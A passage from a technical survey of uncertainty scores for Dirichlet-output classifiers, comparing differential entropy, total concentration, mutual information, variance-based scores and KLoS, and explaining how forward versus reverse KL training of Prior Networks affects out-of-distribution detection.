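where ψ′, the trigamma function, is the derivative of ψ and is always positive. If class i has no evidence yet, α_i is 1 and the second term vanishes. If other classes have evidence, α0 exceeds K and the first term is positive. The first evidence for a previously unsupported class therefore always raises h, unless no class had any.

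Differential entropy h can rise when added evidence increases the total concentration α0. A network that outputs (20, 1, 1) has 19 units of evidence for one class, with h = −4.19 and α0 = 22. Adding five units for the second class gives (20, 6, 1), which raises h to −3.45 and α0 to 27. With 19 units for each of the two classes, the output is (20, 20, 1) and α0 is 41, but h is −3.87, still higher than with evidence for only one class.

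This matters when a system uses h to decide how long to keep computing. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) describes a network that starts from the flat Dirichlet, passes each input through a series of small expert networks, and stops once h falls below a chosen threshold. Each expert adds positive evidence, so total concentration must rise at every step, but Huang notes that evidence against the current prediction can make h spike temporarily. A rule based on h would then keep the network running when its experts disagree, whereas a rule based on α0 would count the contradictory evidence as progress. The drawback is that h does not track the amount of evidence alone.

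As α0 grows, h tends to minus infinity, however the mean changes. This is because the normal approximation is an upper bound on h, and its middle term is largest at the even mean.

### Negative values and the number of classes

Unlike ordinary entropy, differential entropy can be negative, and a value of zero does not mean certainty. For a Dirichlet over two classes, its maximum is 0. With three or more classes it is always negative, even when the Dirichlet expresses complete ignorance. It has no lower limit. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, state that it ranges from minus to plus infinity, but the maximum derived above rules out positive values.

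A value of h therefore means little without the number of classes. The flat Dirichlet has an h of −0.69 for three classes, −12.80 for ten, −359 for a hundred and −5,905 for a thousand. An h of −12.80 can thus mean that a ten-class network has no evidence, but a three-class Dirichlet with an even mean would need a total concentration of about 1.2 million to reach the same value, which represents an enormous amount of evidence.

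A threshold chosen for one problem can fail completely on another. A stopping threshold of −10 is demanding for three classes, but a ten-class version of Huang's network with the same threshold would stop before consulting any expert, because its differential entropy starts at −12.80.

Subtracting the maximum removes this offset, so the flat Dirichlet scores zero for any K, but the scale still depends on K. By the approximation, a tenfold increase in α0 lowers h by about 2.3 with three classes and about 10.4 with ten, because the coefficient of the logarithm is (K − 1)/2. Neither the offset nor the scale affects AUROC for a single classifier.

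### Parameters below 1

For small parameters, the approximation gets the trend wrong, which matters more than its numerical error. As α0 approaches zero with the mean held fixed, the approximate value keeps rising, but the exact value does not. The table gives the exact values for three classes with equal parameters, and the standard deviation of the first class probability.

| Parameters | α0 | h | Standard deviation of π_1 |
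|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | −13.02 | 0.413 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −1.16 | 0.298 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | −0.69 | 0.236 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 9 | −1.22 | 0.149 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | −2.27 | 0.085 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 300 | −4.52 | 0.027 |

The standard deviation falls steadily from top to bottom, while h rises to its maximum at (1, 1, 1) and then falls. The derivative shows that this holds for any number of classes. If every parameter equals a, changing them all together changes h at the rate

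dh/da = K · (a − 1) · [K · ψ′(Ka) − ψ′(a)]

The product x · ψ′(x) decreases as x grows, so the bracket is always negative. The rate is therefore positive when a is below 1 and negative when a is above 1.

h falls much more steeply on the lower side. As a approaches zero, the digamma terms dominate and h behaves like −(K − 1)/a. With three classes, h is −188 at a = 0.01. On the upper side, h changes only with the logarithm of a.

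Differential entropy, h, measures how much of the simplex the mass occupies, regardless of how far apart the occupied parts are. Under a Dirichlet with parameters (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the chance that one of the three classes has a probability above 0.99 is about 41 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent under the flat Dirichlet. The mass is concentrated near the three corners of the triangle, in an effective area of about four millionths of the whole. So h is very low, even though the distribution leaves completely open which class is likely.

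A detector that flags inputs with a high h would therefore treat an output concentrated near the corners as certain. A Dirichlet concentrated at the centre of the triangle would have the same h only if its α0 were about 1.5 million, compared with 0.3 here. Nandy and colleagues trained networks to produce parameters below 1 for unfamiliar images and found that h behaved in an "inverted manner", with large negative values for those images.

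Whether this can happen without such training depends on how the network computes its parameters. If each parameter is the evidence plus 1, none can fall below 1, so the network can't reach that part of the curve. If α_k = e^(z_k), any negative raw score gives a parameter below 1. The raw scores (0, −6, −6) from the earlier cross-entropy example give h ≈ −793. A user of an exponential output should therefore check for parameters below 1 before relying on h. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) describes h as low on in-distribution data and high on OOD data, which assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce nearly flat Dirichlets.

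### The choice of coordinates

A density is probability per unit of area, so its value depends on how area is measured. The formulas above use π_1 to π_(K−1) as coordinates. Measuring area on the triangle in three-dimensional space instead multiplies every area by √3 and adds ½ ln 3 = 0.55 to every h. The flat Dirichlet's h is then −0.14 instead of −0.69, but the ranking of inputs by h stays the same.

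Other coordinates change the order. Instead of the probabilities, take the log-ratios ln(π_k/π_K) for the first K − 1 classes. For a softmax classifier these are simply differences between raw scores, so they are a natural choice. They stretch the regions near the corners and edges, where a small change in probability is a large change in log-ratio. The change of coordinates multiplies the density by the product of all K class probabilities, so the new entropy is

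h − Σ E[ln π_k] = h − Σ (ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0))

For three classes this gives 1.13 for (10, 10, 10), 3.81 for the flat Dirichlet and 7.74 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The corner-heavy Dirichlet is now the most uncertain of the three, instead of the flat one. With equal parameters, this version of the entropy falls steadily as α0 rises, like the variance. The original h falls as the parameters drop below 1 because it measures area in units of probability.

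The usual differential entropy h is a constant minus the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. This divergence is the same in all coordinates, so h isn't arbitrary. But using h means taking the flat Dirichlet as the reference for complete ignorance, and researchers disagree about that choice.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) compares two states of belief about a two-class problem. In one, every probability of the first class between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the other, that probability is either 0 or 1, with equal chances. The paper notes that the uniform distribution is the common representation of complete ignorance, justified by Laplace's principle of indifference or the principle of maximum entropy. Differential entropy fits this convention because it is 0 for the uniform distribution and tends to minus infinity as the mass contracts to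 the two end points. Variance and mutual information rank the two states in the opposite order.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) objects to entropy on more general grounds, because moving probability mass to a different place leaves it unchanged. Take the density 12(q − ½)² for the probability q of the first class, which peaks at the two ends. Swapping the left and right halves of the interval moves the peak to the middle. (The paper's own second example, 3 minus the first density, integrates to 2, so it isn't a valid density.) Both densities have an h of −0.43, but the first is concentrated near 0 and 1, where one class or the other is nearly certain, and the second near ½, where the classes are about equally likely. The paper describes variance as better suited in this respect, but notes that the uniform distribution does not maximise it. On this interval,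 no measure can both rank the uniform distribution highest and increase with the distance between separated masses, because masses at the two end points are as far apart as possible.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also asks which is more uncertain, the uniform distribution or the two end points. It derives uncertainty from the loss used to judge predictions, so the answer depends on that loss. On this view, requiring the uniform distribution to be the most uncertain restricts the choice of loss, and that restriction has to be justified.

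## Where the scores disagree about the same prediction

Total concentration, differential entropy and mutual information can rank two outputs differently by uncertainty. All three are exact functions of the same K Dirichlet parameters, so any disagreement comes from their definitions, not from sampling error.

### Mutual information in closed form

Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of predictions drawn from the Dirichlet. The entropy of the mean is −Σ p_k ln p_k. The expected entropy needs the average of π_k · ln π_k. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by π_k raises the exponent of π_k by 1, and the result is p_k times the density of a Dirichlet with α_k + 1 in place of α_k. Applying the digamma formula for E[ln π_k] to that new Dirichlet gives

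E[π_k ln π_k] = p_k · (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1))

Summing over the classes and changing the sign gives the expected entropy:

E[H(π)] = ψ(α0 + 1) − Σ p_k · ψ(α_k + 1)

The mutual information I is therefore

I = −Σ p_k ln p_k − ψ(α0 + 1) + Σ p_k · ψ(α_k + 1)

For the flat three-class Dirichlet, the expected entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 nats. The entropy of the mean is ln 3 = 1.10 nats, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.27 nats. Dividing by ln 2 = 0.693 converts these values to bits.

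### Four outputs compared

| Output | α0 | h | Entropy of the mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | −0.69 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | −2.27 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.033 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 30 | −4.80 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.028 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | −13.02 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

The scores disagree most about the corner-heavy output, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Of the four outputs, it has the lowest total concentration and the highest mutual information, which both mark it as the most uncertain. But it also has the lowest differential entropy, which marks it as the most certain. A detector based on differential entropy would accept it before (28, 1, 1), which has 27 units of evidence for a single class.

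The Dirichlet outputs (10, 10, 10) and (28, 1, 1) have the same total concentration, so α0 does not distinguish them. Mutual information barely distinguishes them, at 0.033 and 0.028 respectively. Differential entropy separates them clearly. It is 2.53 higher for (10, 10, 10), which therefore covers an effective area about 12.6 times as large.

The flat output (1, 1, 1) is more uncertain than (10, 10, 10) by total concentration, h and mutual information, but its expected entropy is lower. This is reasonable for a measure of data uncertainty, because (10, 10, 10) concentrates on nearly even class mixtures, while the flat output also covers many peaked ones. The corner-heavy output has the lowest expected entropy, slightly below even (28, 1, 1), because nearly every prediction drawn from it strongly favours one class. The entropy of the mean is the same for all three outputs with an even mean.

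The scores can conflict even for a network that adds 1 to its evidence, which cannot produce a corner-heavy output. For (20, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10), the totals α0 are 22 and 30 and the mutual information is 0.038 and 0.033, so both scores rate (20, 1, 1) as more uncertain. The differential entropy h is −4.19 and −2.27, so it rates (10, 10, 10) as more uncertain. If the first output is (25, 1, 1) instead, its α0 is 27 and its mutual information is 0.031. Mutual information then agrees with h, and only α0 rates (25, 1, 1) as more uncertain than (10, 10, 10).

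### What happens as the total falls

Collecting the terms of the formula class by class gives

I = Σ p_k · g(α_k) − g(α0), where g(x) = ψ(x + 1) − ln x

If the mean stays fixed while the total changes, each α_k equals p_k · α0, and

dI/dα0 = (1/α0) · [Σ p_k · φ(α_k) − φ(α0)], where φ(x) = x · ψ′(x + 1) − 1

φ increases with x, and every α_k is smaller than α0, so the weighted average of the φ(α_k) is below φ(α0) and the derivative is negative. Lowering the total at a fixed mean therefore always raises mutual information, even when the total is so low that lowering it further reduces h. For example, going from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) raises mutual information from 0.27 to 0.43 but lowers h from −0.69 to −1.16.

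As α0 approaches zero, the expected entropy vanishes and mutual information approaches its upper limit, the entropy of the mean. For a mean of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), that limit is about 0.11. By this measure, an output with this mean and a total of 0.1 looks more certain than the flat Dirichlet, whose total is thirty times as large. So a detector based on mutual information can miss an unfamiliar input if the network's mean prediction for it is peaked, even when α0 is very low.

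For large parameters g(x) is close to 1/(2x), and the formula reduces to

I ≈ (K − 1)/(2α0)

The approximation does not depend on the mean, which explains why (10, 10, 10) and (28, 1, 1) have nearly the same mutual information. It fails if some parameters are small. Nandy and colleagues compare (34, 34, 34) with (0.01, 0.01, 101.98), which have the same total of 102. The even output has a mutual information of 0.0097 and a differential entropy h of −3.45, while the peaked one has 0.0008 and −199.1.

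### Which question each score answers

Total concentration measures how much evidence the output represents, including the prior. Differential entropy measures how much of the simplex remains plausible. Mutual information measures how much information one label would provide about the class probabilities.

Suppose someone observes one label of the first class and applies the updating rule. Under (10, 10, 10), the predicted probability of that class rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. Under (1, 1, 1) it rises to 0.50, and under (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to 0.85. The last output is concentrated near the corners, so little is uncertain except which class dominates, and a single label resolves most of that uncertainty.

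Mutual information is directly relevant to choosing which inputs to send for labelling, and early work proposed it for that purpose. Using any of the three scores to judge whether an input is unfamiliar requires an extra assumption.

### The dispute over mutual information

Researchers commonly interpret expected entropy as data uncertainty and mutual information as knowledge uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues dispute this in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept that the two quantities add up to the entropy of the mean, but argue that neither measures the kind of uncertainty it is taken to measure.

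The flat Dirichlet illustrates their main objection. It usually stands for complete ignorance, so nearly all its uncertainty should come from missing knowledge. For two classes, however, mutual information is 0.28 bits and expected entropy is 0.72. In the three-class table, mutual information is 0.27 out of 1.10 nats, or 24 per cent. The share shrinks as classes are added, because the mutual information of a flat Dirichlet never exceeds ψ(2) ≈ 0.42 while the total, ln K, keeps growing. It is 16 per cent for ten classes and 6 per cent for a thousand. Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of knowledge and data uncertainty. If total and knowledge uncertainty share a scale and both start at its maximum, data uncertainty must start at zero, even when the labels are noisy.

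They object to expected entropy because it changes with what the learner knows. Starting from (1, 1, 1), adding 27 labels of one class gives (28, 1, 1) and lowers the expected entropy from 0.83 to 0.26. Adding nine labels of each class instead gives (10, 10, 10) and raises it to 1.07. The noise in the data stayed the same in both cases. They trained two kinds of learner on two image datasets, increasing the training set from 1 to 100 per cent of the available images. They expected the estimate of data uncertainty to rise toward a constant, but in three of the four cases it started high and fell.

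A third objection is that mutual information depends on where the distribution lies. Suppose the probability of one class in a two-class problem is spread evenly over the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, or over the equally wide interval from 0.45 to 0.85. The paper gives the mutual information as 0.04 bits for the first interval and 0.08 bits for the second. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect is real but much smaller than the paper reports.

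Mutual information apparently cannot fall when a distribution spreads out around an unchanged mean, although Wimmer and colleagues object that it can. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), four of the five of whom also wrote the original paper, say in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that this claim "seems to be incorrect". Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Spreading the predictions around the same mean leaves the first term unchanged and lowers the second, because entropy is concave, so the difference rises. The example in the original paper moves from equal chances of 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This shifts the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the claim, and mutual information increases anyway, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

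Differential entropy, by contrast, is highest for the flat Dirichlet, as Wimmer and colleagues require, but it falls when the flat Dirichlet spreads further toward the corners around the same mean. Because such spreading is possible, no score can satisfy both demands in their strict form, and choosing between differential entropy and mutual information means choosing which demand to give up. The distance-based *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), which shares its main title with the paper by Sale and Hofman, requires only that total uncertainty be highest for the uniform distribution.

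*Subjective Risk Decomposition* rejects the search for the right list of requirements and instead splits the expected loss under the model's own beliefs into three terms. With a logarithmic loss, two of them are the expected entropy and the mutual information. The third is the KL divergence of the mean prediction from the true class probabilities, which nobody can compute from the output alone. This explains where the formulas come from, but it doesn't make mutual information a measure of ignorance. If a network returns (28, 1, 1) and the first class is wrong, the mutual information is still 0.028, and the error appears only in the KL term.

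### Scores based on variance

Sale and colleagues replace entropy with variance and treat each class as a separate yes-or-no outcome. The total uncertainty for class k is the variance of that outcome, which splits as it did in the discussion of α0:

p_k(1 − p_k) = E[π_k(1 − π_k)] + Var(π_k)

They interpret the average on the right as data uncertainty and Var(π_k) as knowledge uncertainty. Adding up Var(π_k) over the classes gives a score for the whole output, with optional weights if mistakes on some classes cost more than others. For a Dirichlet with equal weights the sum is

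V = (1 − Σ p_k²)/(α0 + 1)

V is 0.513 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), 0.167 for (1, 1, 1), 0.022 for (10, 10, 10) and 0.004 for (28, 1, 1). The ranking is the same as for mutual information, but the last two values now differ by a factor of five.

Sale and colleagues say the advantage of variance is that it stays the same when a distribution shifts without changing shape. They conclude that the score measures how much the learner knows without mixing in data uncertainty. The table supports this only if "how much the learner knows" means how precisely it has located π. If it means the amount of evidence, (10, 10, 10) and (28, 1, 1) should have equal scores, since both sum to 30. The guarantee about shifts doesn't apply to this pair, because a Dirichlet changes shape as its mean moves toward a corner.

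Using variance also does not resolve the objection about the flat Dirichlet. Knowledge uncertainty makes up only a quarter of the flat Dirichlet's total variance for three classes, as calculated earlier, and 9 per cent for ten. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) confirms that the uniform distribution maximises the total variance but not its epistemic part. The choice between the two scores may matter little in practice, at least for ensembles. Sale and colleagues found that their AUROCs differed by at most 0.013 across four pairs of image datasets.

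### Assigning the uncertainty to classes

A doctor using a classifier may want to know whether its uncertainty involves a dangerous disease or only two harmless conditions. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide mutual information among the classes for this purpose. Variance alone is unsuitable because it cannot exceed p_k(1 − p_k). A class with a mean probability of 0.01 therefore has a variance of at most about 0.01, even if the sampled predictions disagree about it as much as they can. Expanding the entropy around the mean to second order gives a score without this problem:

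C_k = Var(π_k)/(2p_k)

The C_k add up to approximately the mutual information, and C_k can approach one half for a rare class.

Toure and Stephens tested the score on photographs of the retina, graded by the severity of diabetic eye disease. The network could defer some cases to a specialist, and they measured how often it missed severe disease among the cases it kept, over all rates of deferral. On this measure, where lower is better, the highest C_k among the severe grades scored 0.285, against 0.436 for mutual information and 0.650 for the summed variances of those grades. The network drew its predictions from a distribution over its weights. When they used dropout instead, the advantage over mutual information almost disappeared, at 0.419 against 0.425, so the benefit depends heavily on how the network produces its samples. (The paper also repeats the disputed claim that mutual information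 can fall when a distribution spreads around a fixed mean.)

For a Dirichlet the decomposition adds nothing. Substituting the Dirichlet variance gives

C_k = (1 − p_k)/(2(α0 + 1)) and Σ C_k = (K − 1)/(2(α0 + 1))

The mean cancels from the sum that approximates mutual information, so the sum ranks inputs exactly as α0 does. It is 0.77 for the corner-heavy output, 0.25 for the flat one, and 0.032 for both (10, 10, 10) and (28, 1, 1). The true mutual information of (28, 1, 1) is 0.028, so the approximation is about 14 per cent too high. Toure and Stephens give a skewness-based check on the approximation, with a practical limit of 0.3. The two minor classes of (28, 1, 1) exceed that limit, at 0.58.

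The individual C_k add no information either. Within one output, the least likely class always gets the largest share. For (28, 1, 1), each minor class gets 0.0156 and the leading class 0.0011, whether or not the network knows especially little about the minor classes. The members of an ensemble can give similar probabilities for one rare class and widely varying probabilities for another, so the two classes can have the same mean but different variances. A Dirichlet cannot represent that difference because all its classes share one total.

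### Comparing the output with a class-specific Dirichlet

*Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition* (Corbière, Lafon and colleagues, 2021) proposes KLoS, a single score meant to rise both when classes are confused and when evidence is missing. The paper compares a photograph of a husky with a drawing of one. For both images, the network's highest class probability is 0.50 and the entropy is 0.97, although the drawing is less familiar. KLoS is 97.85 for the photograph and 104.71 for the drawing.

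KLoS is the KL divergence of the output from a target Dirichlet, which has a parameter τ for the predicted class and 1 for every other class. The value of τ comes from the training loss, so the target is the output that training would favour for a familiar example of that class. A low score means that the output looks like a normal, confident prediction. Writing c for the predicted class and B for the beta function of the target's parameters,

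KLoS = −h + ln B(1, …, τ, …, 1) − (τ − 1) · (ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0))

With τ = 28, the output (28, 1, 1) in the table matches the target exactly and scores zero. Of the other outputs, (10, 10, 10) scores 26.2, (1, 1, 1) scores 34.5 and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 193.2. KLoS thus ranks the four outputs in the same order as mutual information and rates the corner-heavy one the most uncertain, even though its formula contains h. This is because the last term, which penalises a low average log-probability for the predicted class, outweighs the contribution of h.

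KLoS combines two kinds of uncertainty, so a familiar, ambiguous input can get a much higher uncertainty score than one with hardly any evidence. The output (5, 1, 1) represents 4 units of evidence and has a KLoS of 5.1, while (10, 10, 10) represents 27 units and has a KLoS of 26.2. This is useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction, since an even split gives little reason to trust any class, but it is a drawback for finding unfamiliar inputs.

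Unlike the other scores, KLoS also penalises too much evidence. The output (1000, 1, 1) scores 5.2, about the same as (5, 1, 1), although its α0, h and mutual information all indicate high certainty. Corbière and colleagues designed KLoS this way because a network trained without unfamiliar examples may give such examples an unusually high total instead of a low one.

KLoS can miss a wrong prediction because it compares the output with the target for the predicted class, not the true class. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the divergence from the true class's target. In their 2021 tests on CIFAR-10, this estimate reached an AUROC of 81.8 per cent when the task was to detect both misclassified images and images from another dataset, STL-10, against 75.4 for h and 65.0 for mutual information. For the STL-10 images alone, the figures were 67.7, 62.0 and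 61.3, so much of its lead over mutual information came from detecting misclassified images.

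## Training the concentration with examples of unfamiliar data

Cross-entropy does not determine the total concentration α0, so the network needs another training signal to set it. Prior Networks get this signal from an auxiliary set of inputs that are meant to be unfamiliar. The loss trains the network to output a flat Dirichlet for these inputs and a concentrated one for labelled examples.

### A target for each kind of example

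In 2018 Malinin and Gales built the target Dirichlet for a labelled example from a mean and a total concentration. The mean gives each wrong class a small share ε and the correct class the rest, 1 − (K − 1)ε, where K is the number of classes. Multiplying the mean by the total gives the target parameters, t_1 to t_K. The share ε cannot be zero, because Dirichlet parameters must be positive. Very small values of ε also make the loss hard to minimise. The total was 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN, and 100 for CIFAR-10.

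Their 2019 paper uses a simpler rule, which gives every wrong class a target concentration parameter of 1 and the correct class 1 + ν, where ν is a constant, often 100. With three classes and ν = 100, the target for an example of the first class is (101, 1, 1). In both papers, the target for an auxiliary example is the flat Dirichlet.

The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the network's output, which has an exact formula for two Dirichlets:

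KL[Dir(t) ‖ Dir(α)] = ln B(α) − ln B(t) + Σ (t_k − α_k) · (ψ(t_k) − ψ(t0))

Here t0 is the sum of the target parameters. Training lowers the sum of two averages of this divergence, one over the labelled examples and one over the auxiliary examples. The divergence is zero when the output equals the target, and 6.6 when the network returns a flat Dirichlet for an example whose target is (101, 1, 1). Adding a constant to all the raw scores changes the divergence, so this loss determines the total concentration as well as the mean. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, but not for MNIST, Malinin and Gales also added ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled examples.

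Malinin and Gales generated the auxiliary images for the MNIST network with factor analysis, a statistical model that builds each image from a small set of hidden variables, 50 in this case. They increased the variance of those variables so that the images would fall around the edge of the region that real digits occupy. For auxiliary data, the SVHN network used CIFAR-10 photographs, and the CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs of 100 other kinds of object.

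### The 2018 results

On the artificial data with three overlapping classes, described at the start, h stayed low over the whole training region, but entropy did not. The image experiments tested how well each score detects misclassified images and images from another dataset. The table gives the AUROC of each score in per cent, with all scores computed from the Prior Network's output. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, LSUN has photographs of scenes, and TinyImageNet has small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

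| Task | Highest class probability | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified MNIST digits | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.9 |
| Misclassified CIFAR-10 images | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| MNIST against Omniglot | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

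The highest class probability was the best score for finding errors, as expected, since it directly concerns the class that the network chose. Differential entropy was the worst. The gap was wider in AUPR, where the highest probability scored 43.6 per cent and differential entropy 25.5 per cent, because the network misclassified only 0.6 per cent of the MNIST digits.

For unfamiliar images, h was best or tied for best, but any lead was very small. Against SVHN it reached 98.5 per cent, compared with 90.8 for the entropy of an ordinary network. The two networks were also trained differently. The entropy of the Prior Network's own class probabilities reached 98.2, so training with CIFAR-100 images accounts for nearly all of the improvement and the choice of h for 0.3 points.

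Malinin and Gales suspected that the scores agreed because the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 hardly overlap. To create overlap, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the MNIST inputs, whose pixels range from −1 to 1, during training and testing. For the ordinary network, the AUROC of entropy against Omniglot fell from 98.8 to 58.4 per cent. For the Prior Network, the AUROC of h barely changed, from 100.0 to 99.8 per cent, but that of mutual information fell from 99.5 to 22.3 per cent.

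A value so far below 50 means that mutual information consistently rated the familiar inputs as the unfamiliar ones.

### Overlapping classes under the forward divergence

A year later Malinin and Gales found a fault in their loss that produces such reversals. They call the 2018 version the forward KL divergence, because the target is its first argument.

Take an input for which the first two of three classes are equally likely and the third never occurs. In training, half of such inputs have the target (101, 1, 1) and half have (1, 101, 1), but the network has to return one Dirichlet for all of them. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives a condition on the best single output:

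ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0) = the average of E[ln π_k] over the two targets

The left-hand side is the average of ln π_k under the output Dirichlet. The best fit therefore matches the average log-probabilities of the targets, which are −2.61 for each of the first two classes and −5.21 for the third. Its parameters are approximately (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), which put most of the mass near the corners of the simplex.

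The desired output would be concentrated around the midpoint between the first two corners, such as (51, 51, 1). Its average loss under the forward divergence is 193, compared with 3.0 for the corner-heavy fit and 6.6 for the flat Dirichlet. This loss is high because the forward divergence heavily penalises an output that has almost no density where the target has its mass. Each target has its mass near one corner, where (51, 51, 1) has practically none.

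The next table compares four Dirichlets by the three scores.

| Output | α0 | h | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear input, target (101, 1, 1) | 103 | −7.27 | 0.008 |
| Overlap, forward fit (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.73 | −4.27 | 0.62 |
| Overlap, desired (51, 51, 1) | 103 | −5.24 | 0.009 |
| Unfamiliar input, target (1, 1, 1) | 3 | −0.69 | 0.27 |

The forward fit has lower total concentration and higher mutual information than the flat Dirichlet that the loss prescribes for unfamiliar inputs, so both measures mark it as more unfamiliar. Its differential entropy, h, is low, which marks it as familiar. That is correct here, but h is low because the mass gathers near the corners, regardless of how much the network has learned about such inputs.

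Even a small amount of overlap causes this. If only one label in twenty contradicts the majority, the best forward fit has a total concentration of about 2.4, below the flat Dirichlet's 3, and a differential entropy of about −5.0.

The forward fit also distorts the prediction. Its mean is (0.39, 0.39, 0.23), so it assigns 23 per cent to a class that never occurs, whereas the desired output assigns it 1 per cent. This may be one reason forward training needed cross-entropy to classify well.

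Malinin and Gales confirmed the effect on their overlapping artificial classes, using auxiliary points in a thin shell around the data. After forward training, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. Differential entropy remained low inside the training region and high outside it.

### A likely explanation of the noisy digits

The same fault would explain the result on noisy MNIST, where h also kept working while mutual information reversed. This is an inference, because Malinin and Gales showed the effect on artificial data, and one cannot tell from the AUROC values for the noisy digits which Dirichlets produced them.

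This example uses ten classes, the MNIST target total of 1,000 and an ε that gives each wrong class a parameter of 1. For an input that is equally likely to be either of two digits, the best forward fit has a total of about 1.8, a mutual information of 1.13 and an h of about −39. The flat ten-class Dirichlet has a total of 10, a mutual information of 0.37 and an h of −12.8. The ambiguous digit would therefore look more unfamiliar by mutual information than an input with a flat output, and less unfamiliar by h, as in the experiment. The amount of smoothing makes little difference. If each wrong class gets a parameter of 10 instead of 1, the total is still only about 3.9 and h about −20.

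Two further details are consistent with this explanation. The MNIST network was trained without a cross-entropy term to counteract the forward divergence, and mutual information did slightly worse than h even on clean digits, with an AUPR of 90.8 per cent against SEMEION compared with 98.6 per cent for h. On CIFAR-10, where the loss included cross-entropy, the two scores were almost equal.

Evidence from other forward-trained networks is mixed. In 2020 Nandy and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary set. Against TinyImageNet, its AUROC was 71.3 per cent with α0, 73.3 with mutual information and 93.7 with h, which is the expected pattern without any added noise. But the network that Malinin and Gales trained in 2019 with the same loss and the same pair of datasets reached 92.4 with mutual information. So the forward divergence makes the failure possible, but its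 severity must also depend on details of training.

### Reversing the divergence

The remedy that Malinin and Gales proposed in 2019 is to swap the two distributions and minimise KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(t)]. This reverse divergence is

−h − E[ln Dir(π | t)]

where both h and the average refer to the network's output. Apart from a scaling constant, the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters. Averaging the loss over several targets is therefore the same, up to a constant, as using one target with averaged parameters. For (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) the average is (51, 51, 1), the desired output.

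The target for an auxiliary example is a flat Dirichlet, so the loss is the gap between the differential entropy h and its maximum. Training on the auxiliary set therefore maximises h directly, and a high h on similar images afterwards is not independent evidence that the network can detect a lack of knowledge.

The averaging rule also gives the ideal output in places where labelled and auxiliary examples mix. Let p_in and p_out be the densities of the two datasets at an input x, and let γ be the weight of the auxiliary part of the loss. Then

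α_k = 1 + ν · w · P(k | x), with w = p_in/(p_in + γ · p_out)

and the total is α0 = K + ν · w. Class overlap affects only how the evidence divides among the classes. The total depends on how common the input is in the labelled data relative to the auxiliary data. With three classes, ν = 100 and γ = 1, an input four times as common among the labelled examples should get a total of 83.

On the artificial classes, reverse training gave the intended pattern, with low mutual information inside the data and high outside it. It also removed the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the forward-trained network misclassified 14.7 per cent of images when trained without cross-entropy, compared with 7.5 per cent for the reverse-trained network and 8.0 per cent for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the reverse-trained network misclassified 28.1 per cent and the ordinary classifier 30.4 per cent.

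Detection of unfamiliar images also improved. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of mutual information rose from 92.4 to 95.7 per cent against TinyImageNet, from 91.6 to 95.7 against LSUN, and from 97.8 to 98.2 against SVHN. An ensemble of five networks reached 90.3, 93.2 and 89.5 on the same tests without auxiliary images. The 2018 network, which combined the forward divergence with cross-entropy, had already reached 94.3 against TinyImageNet, so part of the gain over forward training could be achieved by simpler means.

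Changing the loss also changes what h measures. Malinin and Gales suggest that h represents knowledge uncertainty after training with the forward loss but total uncertainty after training with the reverse loss. The ideal outputs are consistent with this. Between an input split evenly between two classes and one split evenly among all three, h rises from −5.2 to −3.5 under the reverse loss but stays close to −4.2 under the forward loss. A user who switches losses therefore cannot keep the same threshold for h or interpret it the same way.

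### Corner-heavy outputs for unfamiliar inputs

Nandy and colleagues argue that reverse training still leaves too small a gap between ambiguous familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones. When several classes overlap, the evidence ν divides among them, which flattens the Dirichlet, and unfamiliar inputs are supposed to get flat Dirichlets too.

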